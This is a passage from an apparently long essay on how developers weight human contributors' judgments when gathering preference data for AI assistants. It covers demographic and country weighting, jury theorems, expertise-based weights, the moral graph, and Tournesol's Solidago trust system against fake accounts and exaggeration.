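In the main experiment, ρ is −5 and the designated group has double weight. Outside that group, a label that removes a given amount of error is worth 1.58 times as much for a person at U = 0.77 as for a person at U = 0.87. A member of the designated group at 0.87 still comes ahead of both, because the double weight is greater than the factor of 1.58. The procedure buys the most valuable label, updates that person's U, and repeats until the budget runs out. The errors aren't known in advance, so the procedure estimates them from the predictions of three other AI models.

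Ding and colleagues compared the trained assistants with one trained only on AI-generated labels and one trained only on true labels. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, their method closed 75–86% of the gap between those two assistants in how well they predicted people's preferences, while the best rival method closed 50–59%. The gap is small, so the lead over that rival was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

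The researchers simulated the purchases by revealing labels already in the data, and they used the preferences of synthetic personas for training. They also tested the purchasing step on OpinionQA, which contains real people's answers, but did not train an assistant on it. Because no one was asked for a label during the experiments, the results provide little evidence about people who answer carelessly or decline to answer.

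The choice of priorities strongly affected who got the labels. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a random tenth of the people directed more than a third of the budget to them. But on the two datasets where the researchers compared four settings of the priorities, the choice of setting affected the trained assistants' scores less than picking informative comparisons did. The scores differed by at most 0.13 points across the settings, while the advantage over buying labels at random was at least 0.37 points.

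### Weak traits and heavy weights

Census traits predict opinions only loosely. Ali and colleagues measured how far raters in the same group agreed about toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Careless rating presumably explains some of this disagreement, but a group whose members agree so little has no single view for a developer to find. In one cluster of PRISM conversations, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists. Even on the same question, people differed in which answers they liked.

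Adding more traits to the weighting scheme produces small cells with extreme weights. Suppose a group is 2% of the population and has one member among 1,000 contributors. That person gets a weight of 20, about as much as 20 other contributors, and the effective number of contributors drops from 1,000 to 735. If that person misclicks, the group's recorded answer is wrong.

Survey statisticians often cap such weights. A cap of 5 brings the effective number back to about 985, but the group then holds 0.5% of the total weight instead of 2%. A developer could also merge the cell with a similar one, or predict its members' opinions from people who share some of their traits, as jury learning does. Each method makes the estimate more stable by assuming something about people who did not take part, and the assumption is riskiest for unusual groups.

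Giving one person a weight of 20 also treats them as a spokesperson, although nobody chose them. Wu and Bodhwani think demographic labels are most defensible for defining and checking a population, and least defensible as a guide to what a member must believe. A developer who cares about a small group should recruit more of its members. Fifty would be enough to show whether they disagree with one another.

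### Equal weight per person or per country

When an assistant serves several countries, people can disagree about how much each country should count. India has about 25 times as many people as Italy. If 40% of Indians and 70% of Italians prefer answer A, its support is about 41% when weighted by population and 55% when the two countries count equally.

| Rule | Weight of India to Italy | An Italian's weight relative to an Indian's | Support for A |
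|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | 25 : 1 | 1 | 41% |
| Square root of population | 5 : 1 | 5 | 45% |
| Equal weight per country | 1 : 1 | 25 | 55% |

Giving each person equal weight treats people as equals, but Italy then barely affects the result. Weighting countries equally instead protects distinct languages, laws and customs, but a person's influence then depends on which country they live in.

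The square-root rule comes from the British geneticist Lionel Penrose, who proposed it in 1946 for international assemblies. Suppose each country holds a vote and its delegate then votes with the national majority. A citizen affects the outcome only if the rest of the country is evenly split and the delegate's vote then decides the matter in the assembly. If n citizens vote as if by tossing coins, the chance of an even split is about

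√(2 / (πn))

This comes to roughly 1 in 9,600 for Italy and 1 in 48,000 for India. India has about 25 times as many people as Italy, but an Indian's chance is a fifth of an Italian's, so India's delegate needs five times the voting power of Italy's to make up for it. Voting power here means a delegate's chance of deciding the assembly's vote, which can differ from the delegate's share of the votes.

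Penrose's argument assumes that people vote as if tossing coins. Real electorates lean, and if nobody knows in advance how far a country will lean, the chance of an even split is roughly proportional to 1/n. Weights proportional to population would then be fair. The argument also assumes that each country votes as a block, so it could apply to a developer who fits one reward model per country and lets the models vote on each answer. If a developer pools individual judgments instead, equal weight per person already gives everyone the same power. Using the table's 5:1 weights on pooled judgments is a compromise between equal weight per person and equal weight per country.

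How many people to recruit in each country is a separate decision. A developer who wants to know what Italians think needs enough Italians, whatever their eventual weight. If the developer recruits 1,000 people from each country and weights them so that every person in the two populations counts equally, the pool of 2,000 has an effective number of about 1,080, because the Italians contribute almost nothing to the combined figure. Their answers still give an accurate picture of what Italians think, which the developer can use if the assistant can answer differently in Italy. A question about Italian tenancy law or table manners doesn't need a combined answer from both countries. The choice between the three rules matters for behaviour that has to be the same everywhere, such as whether the assistant may lie to a user for the user's own good.

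## Expertise as a ground for extra weight

Besides weighting contributors by whom they represent, as in the last section, a developer can give extra weight to those who are more likely to be right. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood thinner, a pharmacist will pick the correct answer more often than a random user will, so a developer who counts the two equally gets a less accurate assistant. Whether the same reasoning applies to questions about eviction or hitting a dog depends partly on whether anyone can be an expert on what people ought to value.

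### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest mathematical result on this subject favours large groups over experts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the French mathematician Condorcet considered in 1785 a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is right. Each of n people, with n odd, picks the right answer with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

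sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above 1/2, this chance rises with n and approaches 1. When each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. When each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time.

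The theorem assumes that everybody is equally competent. Suppose instead that one expert is right 90% of the time and four other people are right 60% of the time. The majority is right if the expert and at least two of the others are right, or if the expert is wrong and at least three of the others are right:

0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786

The expert alone would have been right 90% of the time, so giving the other four an equal vote lowers accuracy to 78.6%.

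### Log-odds weights

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for people of unequal competence in 1982. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) states their result, the rule that makes the fewest errors is a weighted majority vote in which person i has the weight

w(i) = ln(p(i) / (1 − p(i)))

Each vote's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. If answers A and B start out equally likely, a vote for A from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply the odds in turn, so their logarithms add up, and the answer with the larger total is more probable. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is a reason to choose the other answer.

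The expert, who is right 90% of the time, has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Each of the other four is right 60% of the time and has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Their combined weight is only 1.62, so the expert always decides the outcome and the group is right 90% of the time. Six such people would have a combined weight of 2.43 and could overrule the expert if they all agreed. They would be right in 56% of those cases. But they would seldom all disagree with the expert, so having six raises the group's accuracy only to 90.1%.

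Weaker contributors help more when there are several experts. Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time and three other people are each right 60% of the time. If the majority of the three decides whenever the experts disagree, the group is right 92.7% of the time, which is better than either expert alone. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) likewise describes a group that outperforms its best member by giving some weight to less competent voters.

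The rule is only guaranteed to be best if there is a right answer, people's errors are independent and the developer knows how competent each person is. Small mistakes about competence need not matter much. In *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) consider five experts who are right 90%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. The best weights give 90% accuracy and equal weights give 82%. They then let a judge who is right only 60% of the time set the weights by how often each expert agrees with the judge. The resulting weights are far too small but still give 89.8% accuracy, because only their relative sizes matter.

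Overrating an expert does more harm. If the expert in the first example is actually right only 70% of the time, letting that person decide alone is less accurate than a simple majority, which is right 71.7% of the time. The expert must be right about 73% of the time to do better alone than a simple majority.

Giving experts extra weight is also risky when they share errors. Five doctors who are each right 90% of the time have a combined weight of 11, enough to overrule 27 unanimous people who are each right 60% of the time. But if all five learned the same mistake from the same textbook, they are about as informative as one doctor and deserve a combined weight of 2.2. Secret voting doesn't solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who never influence one another still make correlated errors if they rely on the same evidence or concepts, and that even a huge group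 cannot be more accurate than its shared evidence allows.

### Measuring competence without an answer key

A developer can test contributors' expertise with questions whose answers it already knows. *Test-time collective prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues, 2021) mentions that forecasters and risk analysts use agreed "seed questions" for this purpose. When people's numerical estimates, such as the chance of a side effect, are independent and unbiased, the best weights are inversely proportional to each person's average squared error. Someone who typically misses by 2 points then gets nine times the weight of someone who misses by 6.

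Short tests give rough weights. A contributor who answers 18 of 20 seed questions correctly might have a true accuracy anywhere from 68% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval), so the right log-odds weight could be between 0.8 and 4.4. A test also measures competence only at the kind of question that its writers can answer.

Often there is no test at all. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that an assistant's users may know their subject better than hired annotators, but the developer can't supervise them as it would paid staff. The paper proposes estimating how attentive each user is from that user's past choices. Much of the work on this problem goes back to a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, which estimates the right answers and people's competence together:

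1. Start with a guess at the right label for each item, for example the majority's.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out how often each contributor gives the right label.
3. Use these rates as weights and work out how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Dawid–Skene works well when questions have correct answers. *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020) found it preferable to majority vote for combining crowd workers' judgments about which sentences contain advice. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), twelve simulated annotators labeled items whose true labels the researchers already knew. When five were experts and seven were mediocre, Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more often than majority vote. When annotators' errors depended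 on which label was correct, its lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points, because it can estimate a separate error rate for each label.

In that simulation, an annotator who disagreed with the true label was wrong by definition. On a question of values, the method cannot distinguish a mistake from a principled disagreement. Suppose seven people judge 20 answers about dogs as acceptable or unacceptable. All seven agree on the ten answers about food and exercise. The other ten answers recommend physical discipline, and five people accept all ten while two reject all ten.

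The majority labeled every discipline answer acceptable. A simplified version of the method might estimate a single accuracy for each person as (labels right + 1) / (labels given + 2), so that no one's estimate reaches 100%.

| | Five who accept discipline | Two who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the majority's | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Estimated accuracy | 95.5% | 50% |
| Weight of each person | 3.04 | 0 |

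Nothing changes in the next round, so the method stops. It treats two people with consistent moral views as if they were guessing, and calculates odds of about four million to one that the discipline answers are acceptable, on a 5–2 split. If 15 of the 20 answers had concerned discipline, the two would have a weight of −0.98, and their rejection of an answer would count as evidence that it was acceptable. The full method would estimate that the two reject too many acceptable answers, and would discount their rejections. The two would also lose influence on a factual question, such as whether hitting a dog makes it more aggressive, even if they knew more about it than the others.

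*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes that annotators' values can also lead them to disagree about hate speech. A developer who wants to weight contributors by competence should therefore measure it on questions with checkable answers and apply the weights only to similar questions.

### Plural votes and epistocracy

Some philosophers would give better-informed people more power over political questions too, including questions of value. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that nearly every adult should have a vote, and that people whose education or occupation suggested better judgment should have two or more. An employer might get more votes than a labourer, and a university graduate more than someone without a degree. Mill opposed giving extra votes for wealth itself, and thought a poor person should be able to earn them by examination.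 He insisted that the educated should never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else combined.

In the country from the last section, 35% of people are graduates, and 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else support answer A. With equal votes, A gets 47% and loses. With two votes for each graduate, A gets 50.4% and wins. Graduates then hold 52% of the votes, so Mill's limit would rule out even one extra vote per graduate.

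Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues mainly that a vote is a form of power over other people. A defendant can reasonably object to a jury that ignored the evidence, and citizens can object in the same way to an electorate that doesn't know what it is voting on. A similar argument applies to AI assistants, since a user who follows bad advice is harmed by the contributors' ignorance.

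David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others how a society should be run, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. A neighbour who knows more than I do about nutrition may be right about my diet, but that does not give her authority over what I eat. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the wise are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him as holding that those with less power could rightfully object unless others had proved them incompetent beyond reasonable doubt.

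This reply is strongest where the assistant's answers bind people, as in the housing office example, and weaker where users are free to ignore them. Even then, the developer owes an explanation to contributors whose views get less weight on questions of value.

Estlund also has an objection that doesn't depend on authority. Educated people tend to be richer than the rest of the population and to come from more privileged families, and they may share biases that their education does not correct and that nobody has yet identified. Extra votes for graduates could therefore make decisions worse even if education by itself improves people's judgment.

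Brennan answers by separating the effects of knowledge from those of background. Everyone states a preference, takes a short test of political knowledge and reports demographic details such as income, sex and race. Statisticians then estimate what the whole population would want if everyone had passed the test and its demographic make-up stayed the same. If well-informed graduates still support A at 60% and well-informed non-graduates at 40%, the estimate is 47%, and A loses as it did with equal votes. A developer could apply the same method to preference data, but would still have to decide what belongs in the test. People who know more may also differ from others in ways that no survey records, so knowledge may not be why their views differ.

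Degrees are a poor measure of competence on a particular question. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a video-rating platform that asks contributors to report their degrees and expertise but applies the principle "one contributor, one unit force".

### Moral expertise

Log-odds weights on moral questions make sense only if some people are better than others at answering them. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that this is plausible, because someone who can spend all day on a moral problem, knows others' arguments and is trained to spot a bad inference should, other things being equal, reach better conclusions than someone who has never thought about it. Experience can also provide expertise, since a person who has lived through an eviction may notice harms that a philosopher would miss.

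The objection that moral questions have no right answers may be less damaging than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems need only some standard of correctness that is independent of the vote. If a society constructs its morality, that standard could be what the society had already settled on.

A more practical objection is that we can't check who the experts are. We can test an engineer's work by seeing whether the bridge stands, but we have no comparable test for the judgment that it is wrong to hit a dog. Trained philosophers also disagree about basic moral theory. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas influenced their judgments about as much as it did other people's. Since the order is morally irrelevant, this is some evidence against their expertise, though they may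 still judge better than others when they have time to reflect.

I think these arguments support giving moral experts a hearing rather than extra votes. A patient who defers to a pharmacist about a drug interaction usually can't check the pharmacology. If a philosopher has a good argument against hitting dogs, though, a developer can show it to the contributors before they judge, and those it persuades will vote accordingly. Contributors may fail to appreciate a good argument, but so may the developer, which would have to judge the arguments itself before giving their authors more weight.

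### Experts on facts, everyone on ends

A natural compromise is to let experts estimate what will happen and let everyone decide, with equal weight, how good or bad each result would be. The score of a recommendation is then

sum over outcomes of (experts' probability of the outcome) × (people's average value for it)

Suppose a user with knee pain asks whether to have surgery or do exercises. Surgeons estimate that surgery relieves pain in 60% of patients and causes a serious complication in 5%, while exercise relieves pain in 45% and causes no complications. If relief is worth 1 and a complication −L, surgery is better when 0.60 − 0.05 × L is more than 0.45, or L is below 3. If people put L at 4 on average, the assistant should recommend exercise. If new evidence shows that only 3% of surgery patients have a complication, the threshold rises to 5 and the assistant should recommend surgery,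 even though nobody's values have changed.

Ordinary preference data doesn't allow this division of labour, because someone who picks the surgery answer gives one judgment that mixes both parts. Asking about the parts separately can also change the result. Suppose Ana thinks that surgery works better and that the benefit is worth the risk, Ben accepts only the first claim, and Carla accepts only the second. Each claim wins two to one, which favours surgery, but only Ana accepts both, so a direct vote on surgery fails by two to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which procedure is more accurate depends on whether people are better at judging the separate claims or the conclusion.

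Facts and values are much harder to separate in mental health care. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses by four AI models. The models were responding to invented messages from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or eating disorders. The psychiatrists shared instructions and a scoring guide that covered eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. They disagreed most about responses to suicide and self-harm and least about those on ADHD. On some measures, their average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

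In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by describing coherent but incompatible approaches. One put safety first, another focused more on keeping the person engaged, and the third focused more on cultural context. If a reply directs a suicidal user straight to a crisis line, the first psychiatrist may see it as responsible, while the second may see it as a way to end the conversation.

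To apply the compromise here, a developer would ask the psychiatrists how likely each reply is to prevent a death or to drive the user away, and ask the public how to weigh these outcomes against each other. But Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance, and a rater who sees one message knows much less than a clinician who sees the patient. The psychiatrists rated responses by an overall sense of risk, which combines an estimate of what might happen with a view about how much risk is tolerable. Averaging their scores could favour a reply that none of them would give. Dawid–Skene would tend to give less weight to whichever psychiatrist disagreed with the other two.

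Jafari and colleagues also argue that larger pools of annotators would not resolve such disagreements. Three people can show that the disagreement exists, but it would take a larger pool to measure how common each approach is among psychiatrists.

Medical experts agree more when the task is to mark answers as correct or incorrect. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), combining several physicians' ratings settled most of the labels. So "medicine" is too broad for setting weights. A developer would have to set them question by question, or even give one contributor different weights for different aspects of the same answer.

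### What trained and untrained raters judge differently

Developers also have a practical reason to rely on experts. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, and that only the best annotations can improve them further. But experts who disagree with laypeople are not always more accurate, because the two groups may be judging different things.

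In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers with graduate training and 516 college-educated general readers compared short passages by humans and AI without knowing which was which. When the AI worked from instructions and a few examples, the trained writers chose its text for writing quality about 27% of the time, compared with about 57% for the general readers (both figures are calculated from the reported odds ratios). The writers also agreed with each other more about quality, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 among the general readers.

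Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected the low agreement, because tastes in literature vary, so it may not be a good reason to discount the general readers. The trained writers' preferences deserve extra weight if the product is a writing tool for novelists, but if it writes stories for the public, a reader who enjoys a passage isn't making a mistake. The trained writers had also written the human passages. Although none of them judged their own, their shared training may have made them favour writing like theirs.

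*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that fine-tuning the AI on an author's complete works reduced the difference between experts and lay readers from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant. After fine-tuning, the trained writers preferred the AI's text for quality 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%. The effect of giving experts extra weight therefore depends on which answers the contributors compare, and a developer should check it again when the model changes.

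Experts can also be poor judges of whether other people will understand an answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' medical answers. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The sample is tiny, and the laypeople trusted Gemini's more accurate answers more. Still, it makes sense to let physicians judge whether an answer is correct and patients judge whether it is clear.

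Similarly, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about more subjective qualities. Where experts agreed substantially, AI models matched their judgments better than crowd workers did. A developer may have little need to give experts extra weight in those areas, since a model can supply similar judgments cheaply.

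### The moral graph

Another approach is to let contributors decide which values are wise, without giving anybody extra votes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested this with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that the rioters of January 6 used. The process had four steps:

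1. A chatbot that ran on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what an assistant should consider when it answers. If someone offered a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to.
2. It summarised the result as a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. A card about autonomy, for example, might include helping the person make her own choice without imposing an agenda.
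3. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser.
4. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Each value gets a base score and passes a share of its total, usually 85%, along its arrows to the values people consider wiser. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than three other values, and value D wiser than A. With a base score of 1, A gets 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55 and D gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. D ranks first, even though A has three arrows pointing to it and D has only one.

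The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The approach also scored higher on such questions than two consultations the researchers ran on Polis.

Klingefjord and colleagues then looked for signs that experts' values had risen to the top of the ranking. They counted participants as experts on the abortion question if they had had or considered an abortion, which participants mentioned in 60 conversations. The value these people expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers ranked values by direct votes.

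This answers part of Estlund's objection, because nobody has to identify the experts beforehand and everyone's judgment has equal weight. The evidence about expertise is thin, though, because it concerns one value on one question, and that value appeared in only 22% of the 60 conversations. Participants can also have unequal influence despite their equal weight. In the example, D drops from first place to last if its single arrow disappears, so the people who judged the story behind that arrow have more influence than those who judged any other. Five hundred participants with three stories each supply about 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per arrow on average, and a majority among 15 people is weak evidence of what Americans think.

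The stories are a bigger problem because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have been responding to a persuasive story rather than to the values in it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and suggest using accounts of real people changing their minds instead. They could also have shown some participants a story that moved between the same two values in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of both directions, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

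*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the moral graph as part of a wider programme for building AI and institutions around richer descriptions of people's values. The median participant in Klingefjord and colleagues' study finished in 15 minutes, so a developer could gather the data with modest effort. But the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer the resulting assistant.

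## Trust as a ground for weight

Trust concerns whether an account belongs to one real person, who uses no other account and gives their own judgment sincerely and with care. It differs from expertise, which concerns whether a contributor is likely to be right. A pharmacist who runs forty accounts may know a great deal about drugs, but a developer shouldn't count her forty times. A tenant who knows nothing about pharmacology can be fully trustworthy in this sense. Researchers sometimes use the word differently. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use "trust" between participants as a measure of how accurate their predictions are, which is closer to expertise.

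Trust matters as much for questions of value as for questions of fact, because a developer can ask whether a contributor's judgment is sincere even when the question has no correct answer.

### Fake accounts, careless judgments and exaggeration

If a developer can't tell which accounts belong to whom, a rule meant to count every person equally will count every account equally instead. Suppose 70 people prefer answer A and 30 prefer answer B. If one of the 30 opens 41 more accounts, B wins by 71 to 70. Gaining influence through many fake accounts is called a Sybil attack. Fake accounts are easy to make. In their 2021 description of the video-rating platform Tournesol, Hoang and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 6 billion of them within a year, although probably few of those were related to training AI.

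Careless contributors are real people who don't look properly at what they judge. A single careless choice looks the same as an unusual opinion, so developers look for patterns, such as the inconsistent answers that Ghafouri and colleagues used to filter annotators. Tournesol records how long people take to rate videos and how they move the rating slider. Paying people to agree with one another is a risky remedy, because a rater can collect the reward by guessing what most people will choose, without reading anything. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* warns that such rewards can encourage answers that carry little information.

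Strategic contributors may read carefully and then misreport what they think. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain. Hao and Duan attribute this to a desire for more influence over a combined forecast, but forecasters may also expect more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine. In the second, a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers gave false answers about their demographics, experience or devices to get better-paid tasks. Neither group was trying to steer a language model, but false demographics would undermine the weights in the section on representativeness. A young worker who claims to be over 65 could receive several times the weight of a young worker who answers honestly.

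### How Solidago assigns trust

Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe Tournesol's defences against fake accounts and exaggeration. Contributors choose two videos and move a slider to show which one they would recommend more widely. Solidago turns these comparisons into a public score for each video in six steps:

1. It gives every account a trust score between 0 and 1.
2. It turns trust into a voting right on each video, which is the account's weight there.
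3. It fits scores to each person's own comparisons, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that takes account of how far they moved the slider.
4. It puts different people's scores on a common scale, using up to 100 of the most active reasonably trusted users as a reference.
5. It combines the scores under a rule that caps each person's pull.
6. It converts the result to a number between −100 and 100.

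An account starts with a pretrust of 1 if its owner confirms an email address at a domain where people can't easily create many addresses. The World Health Organization's domain qualifies, but Proton Mail's doesn't. All other accounts start at 0, but users can vouch that another account belongs to a human who uses no other account on the platform.

If user u vouches for n(u) accounts, each vouch has a strength of 1 / (5 + n(u)). The 5 is there because Solidago treats everyone as having also vouched five times for a "sink", an account that doesn't exist. An algorithm called LipschiTrust then repeats the following update until the scores settle:

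trust(v) ← min(1, pretrust(v) + 0.8 × sum over u vouching for v of trust(u) / (5 + n(u)))

The factor of 0.8 reduces trust each time one account passes it to another. The table shows how much trust a fully trusted user can pass on directly.

| Accounts the user vouches for | Trust each one receives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.640 |
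| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.796 |

The total never exceeds 0.8. Without the sink, one vouch would pass on 0.8 and a second would cut the first friend's share to 0.4, so users would have a reason not to vouch for anyone else. With the sink, the second vouch reduces the first friend's share by only 0.019.

Accounts that receive trust can pass some of it on, so a user's full effect can be greater than 0.8. If β is the decay factor and T(u) is the trust that user u would have if Solidago ignored u's own vouches, Hoang and colleagues prove that

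total change in everyone's trust due to u's vouches ≤ β / (1 − β) × T(u)

With β = 0.8, the limit is 4 × T(u), where 4 is the sum of the series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …. Earlier methods of spreading trust through a network, such as EigenTrust, did not guarantee such a limit.

An attacker can get close to the limit. Suppose a fully trusted user vouches for 100 fake accounts, which all vouch for one another. Each fake account gets a trust of 0.032, for a total of 3.2. Even a million fake accounts could not get more than 4 in total. Accounts with no chain of vouches from a pretrusted user get nothing.

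### From trust to voting rights and scores

Tournesol's users wanted untrusted people to have some influence too. For each video, Solidago therefore adds up its raters' trust, counting people who rate the video privately at half, and sets an allowance:

allowance = 2 + 0.1 × total trust

It then raises every voting right below a certain minimum to that minimum. The minimum is the highest value, up to 1, that keeps the total increase within the allowance.

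If the trust of a video's trusted raters sums to 10, the allowance is 3. A hundred untrusted people who rate the video publicly get a voting right of 0.03 each, and ten thousand get 0.0003 each. Either way, they together hold 3 of the 13 units of voting rights, or 23%. In the example of the 41 fake accounts, if the 100 real people are fully trusted and none of them vouches for the fakes, the fakes share an allowance of 12. B then gets 42 units instead of 71, and A wins with 70.

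The protection is weaker for videos that few trusted people have rated. If only one fully trusted person has rated a video, untrusted accounts can hold 2.1 of the 3.1 units, or 68%. Solidago relies on the way it combines scores to limit the damage. In its simplest form, the combined score is the number m that minimises

m² / (2L) + sum over i of w(i) × |m − x(i)|

where x(i) is person i's score for the video, w(i) is their voting right and L is 0.1. The first term pulls m towards 0, the score of a video that nobody has rated. Each person pulls m towards their own score with a force of w(i), no matter how far away that score is. Adding or removing a person therefore moves m by at most L × w(i), or 0.1 for someone with a full voting right. If ten fully trusted people score a video at 2, m is 1. If one of them reports 1,000 instead, m is still 1.

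Solidago's full rule also accounts for uncertainty in each person's scores. It targets a low quantile instead of the median, to favour videos that most people think are good over videos that half the community loves and half hates. When Hoang and colleagues varied the quantile, the videos that fell most in the rankings were political or about divisive subjects such as eating meat.

Tournesol recommends only videos with a displayed score of at least 20, where

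displayed score = 100 × m / √(1 + m²)

Two people with full voting rights can raise m to at most 0.2, which gives a displayed score of 19.6, so a recommendation takes at least three people. The same limit stops fake accounts that act alone, because on a video that nobody else has rated they share an allowance of 2 and can't get past 19.6, however many there are. But if an attacker controls one pretrusted account and has it vouch for 100 fakes as described above, together they hold about 6.6 units, and the cap permits a displayed score of up to 55. The system's security therefore depends heavily on the pretrusted accounts.

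### Solidago in simulation and in use

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated communities of 30 users and 50 videos, with 100 random runs. The untrustworthy users' ratings were opposite to the rough consensus of the trustworthy ones. With a small L, the final scores still correlated positively with the true ones when most users were untrustworthy (the paper prints "trustworthy" here, apparently by mistake). When most users were trustworthy, a larger L gave more accurate scores, because the tight cap set by a small L also restricts honest users.

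The simulation's assumptions favor the trust system. All pretrusted users are trustworthy, and untrustworthy users receive vouches only from one another, so their trust is always zero. The test therefore doesn't cover attackers who hack a trusted account or persuade an honest user to vouch for them.

Tournesol has used Solidago since September 2023. By the time of the paper, more than 10,000 active users had supplied over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. Several active users thought the new system interpreted their judgments better, but the researchers did not survey users systematically. They report no test against a real attack and offer no security guarantee for the six steps as a whole. The deployment shows the method can run at this scale, but gives little evidence about how well it resists manipulation.

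### Why averages reward exaggeration

Trusted people can still misreport, and some aggregation rules give them a reason to. Suppose five landlords say how many weeks an assistant should advise waiting before starting an eviction, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5. If the landlord who wants 8 weeks reports 23, the average becomes exactly 8. A limit on the scale would reduce this landlord's influence, but reporting the maximum would still bring the average closer to 8.

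The median is also 5, and it stays at 5 when the landlord reports 23. The landlord who wants 4 weeks can't lower it by reporting 0 either, and reporting more than 5 would move it further from 4. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The median is strategyproof when the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side.

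The economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which other rules have this property. As *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) explains his result, any such rule that uses only people's favourite points, treats people alike and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another must be a kind of median. The developer may add some fixed reports of its own before taking the median, but can't use an average. There is some evidence that people respond to these incentives. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) cites a 2015 finding that people misreport more when ordinary least squares, which works like an average, fits a line to their reports than when a strategyproof method does.

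Contributors to preference data can exaggerate even though they choose between answers instead of reporting numbers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators may act strategically once they understand the aggregation rule, as the minority did in the earlier Borda example. In an example from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the developer learns how much each person values each quality of an answer. Suppose Ana cares only about thoroughness and Ben only about warmth.

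| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 0.5 | 0.75 |
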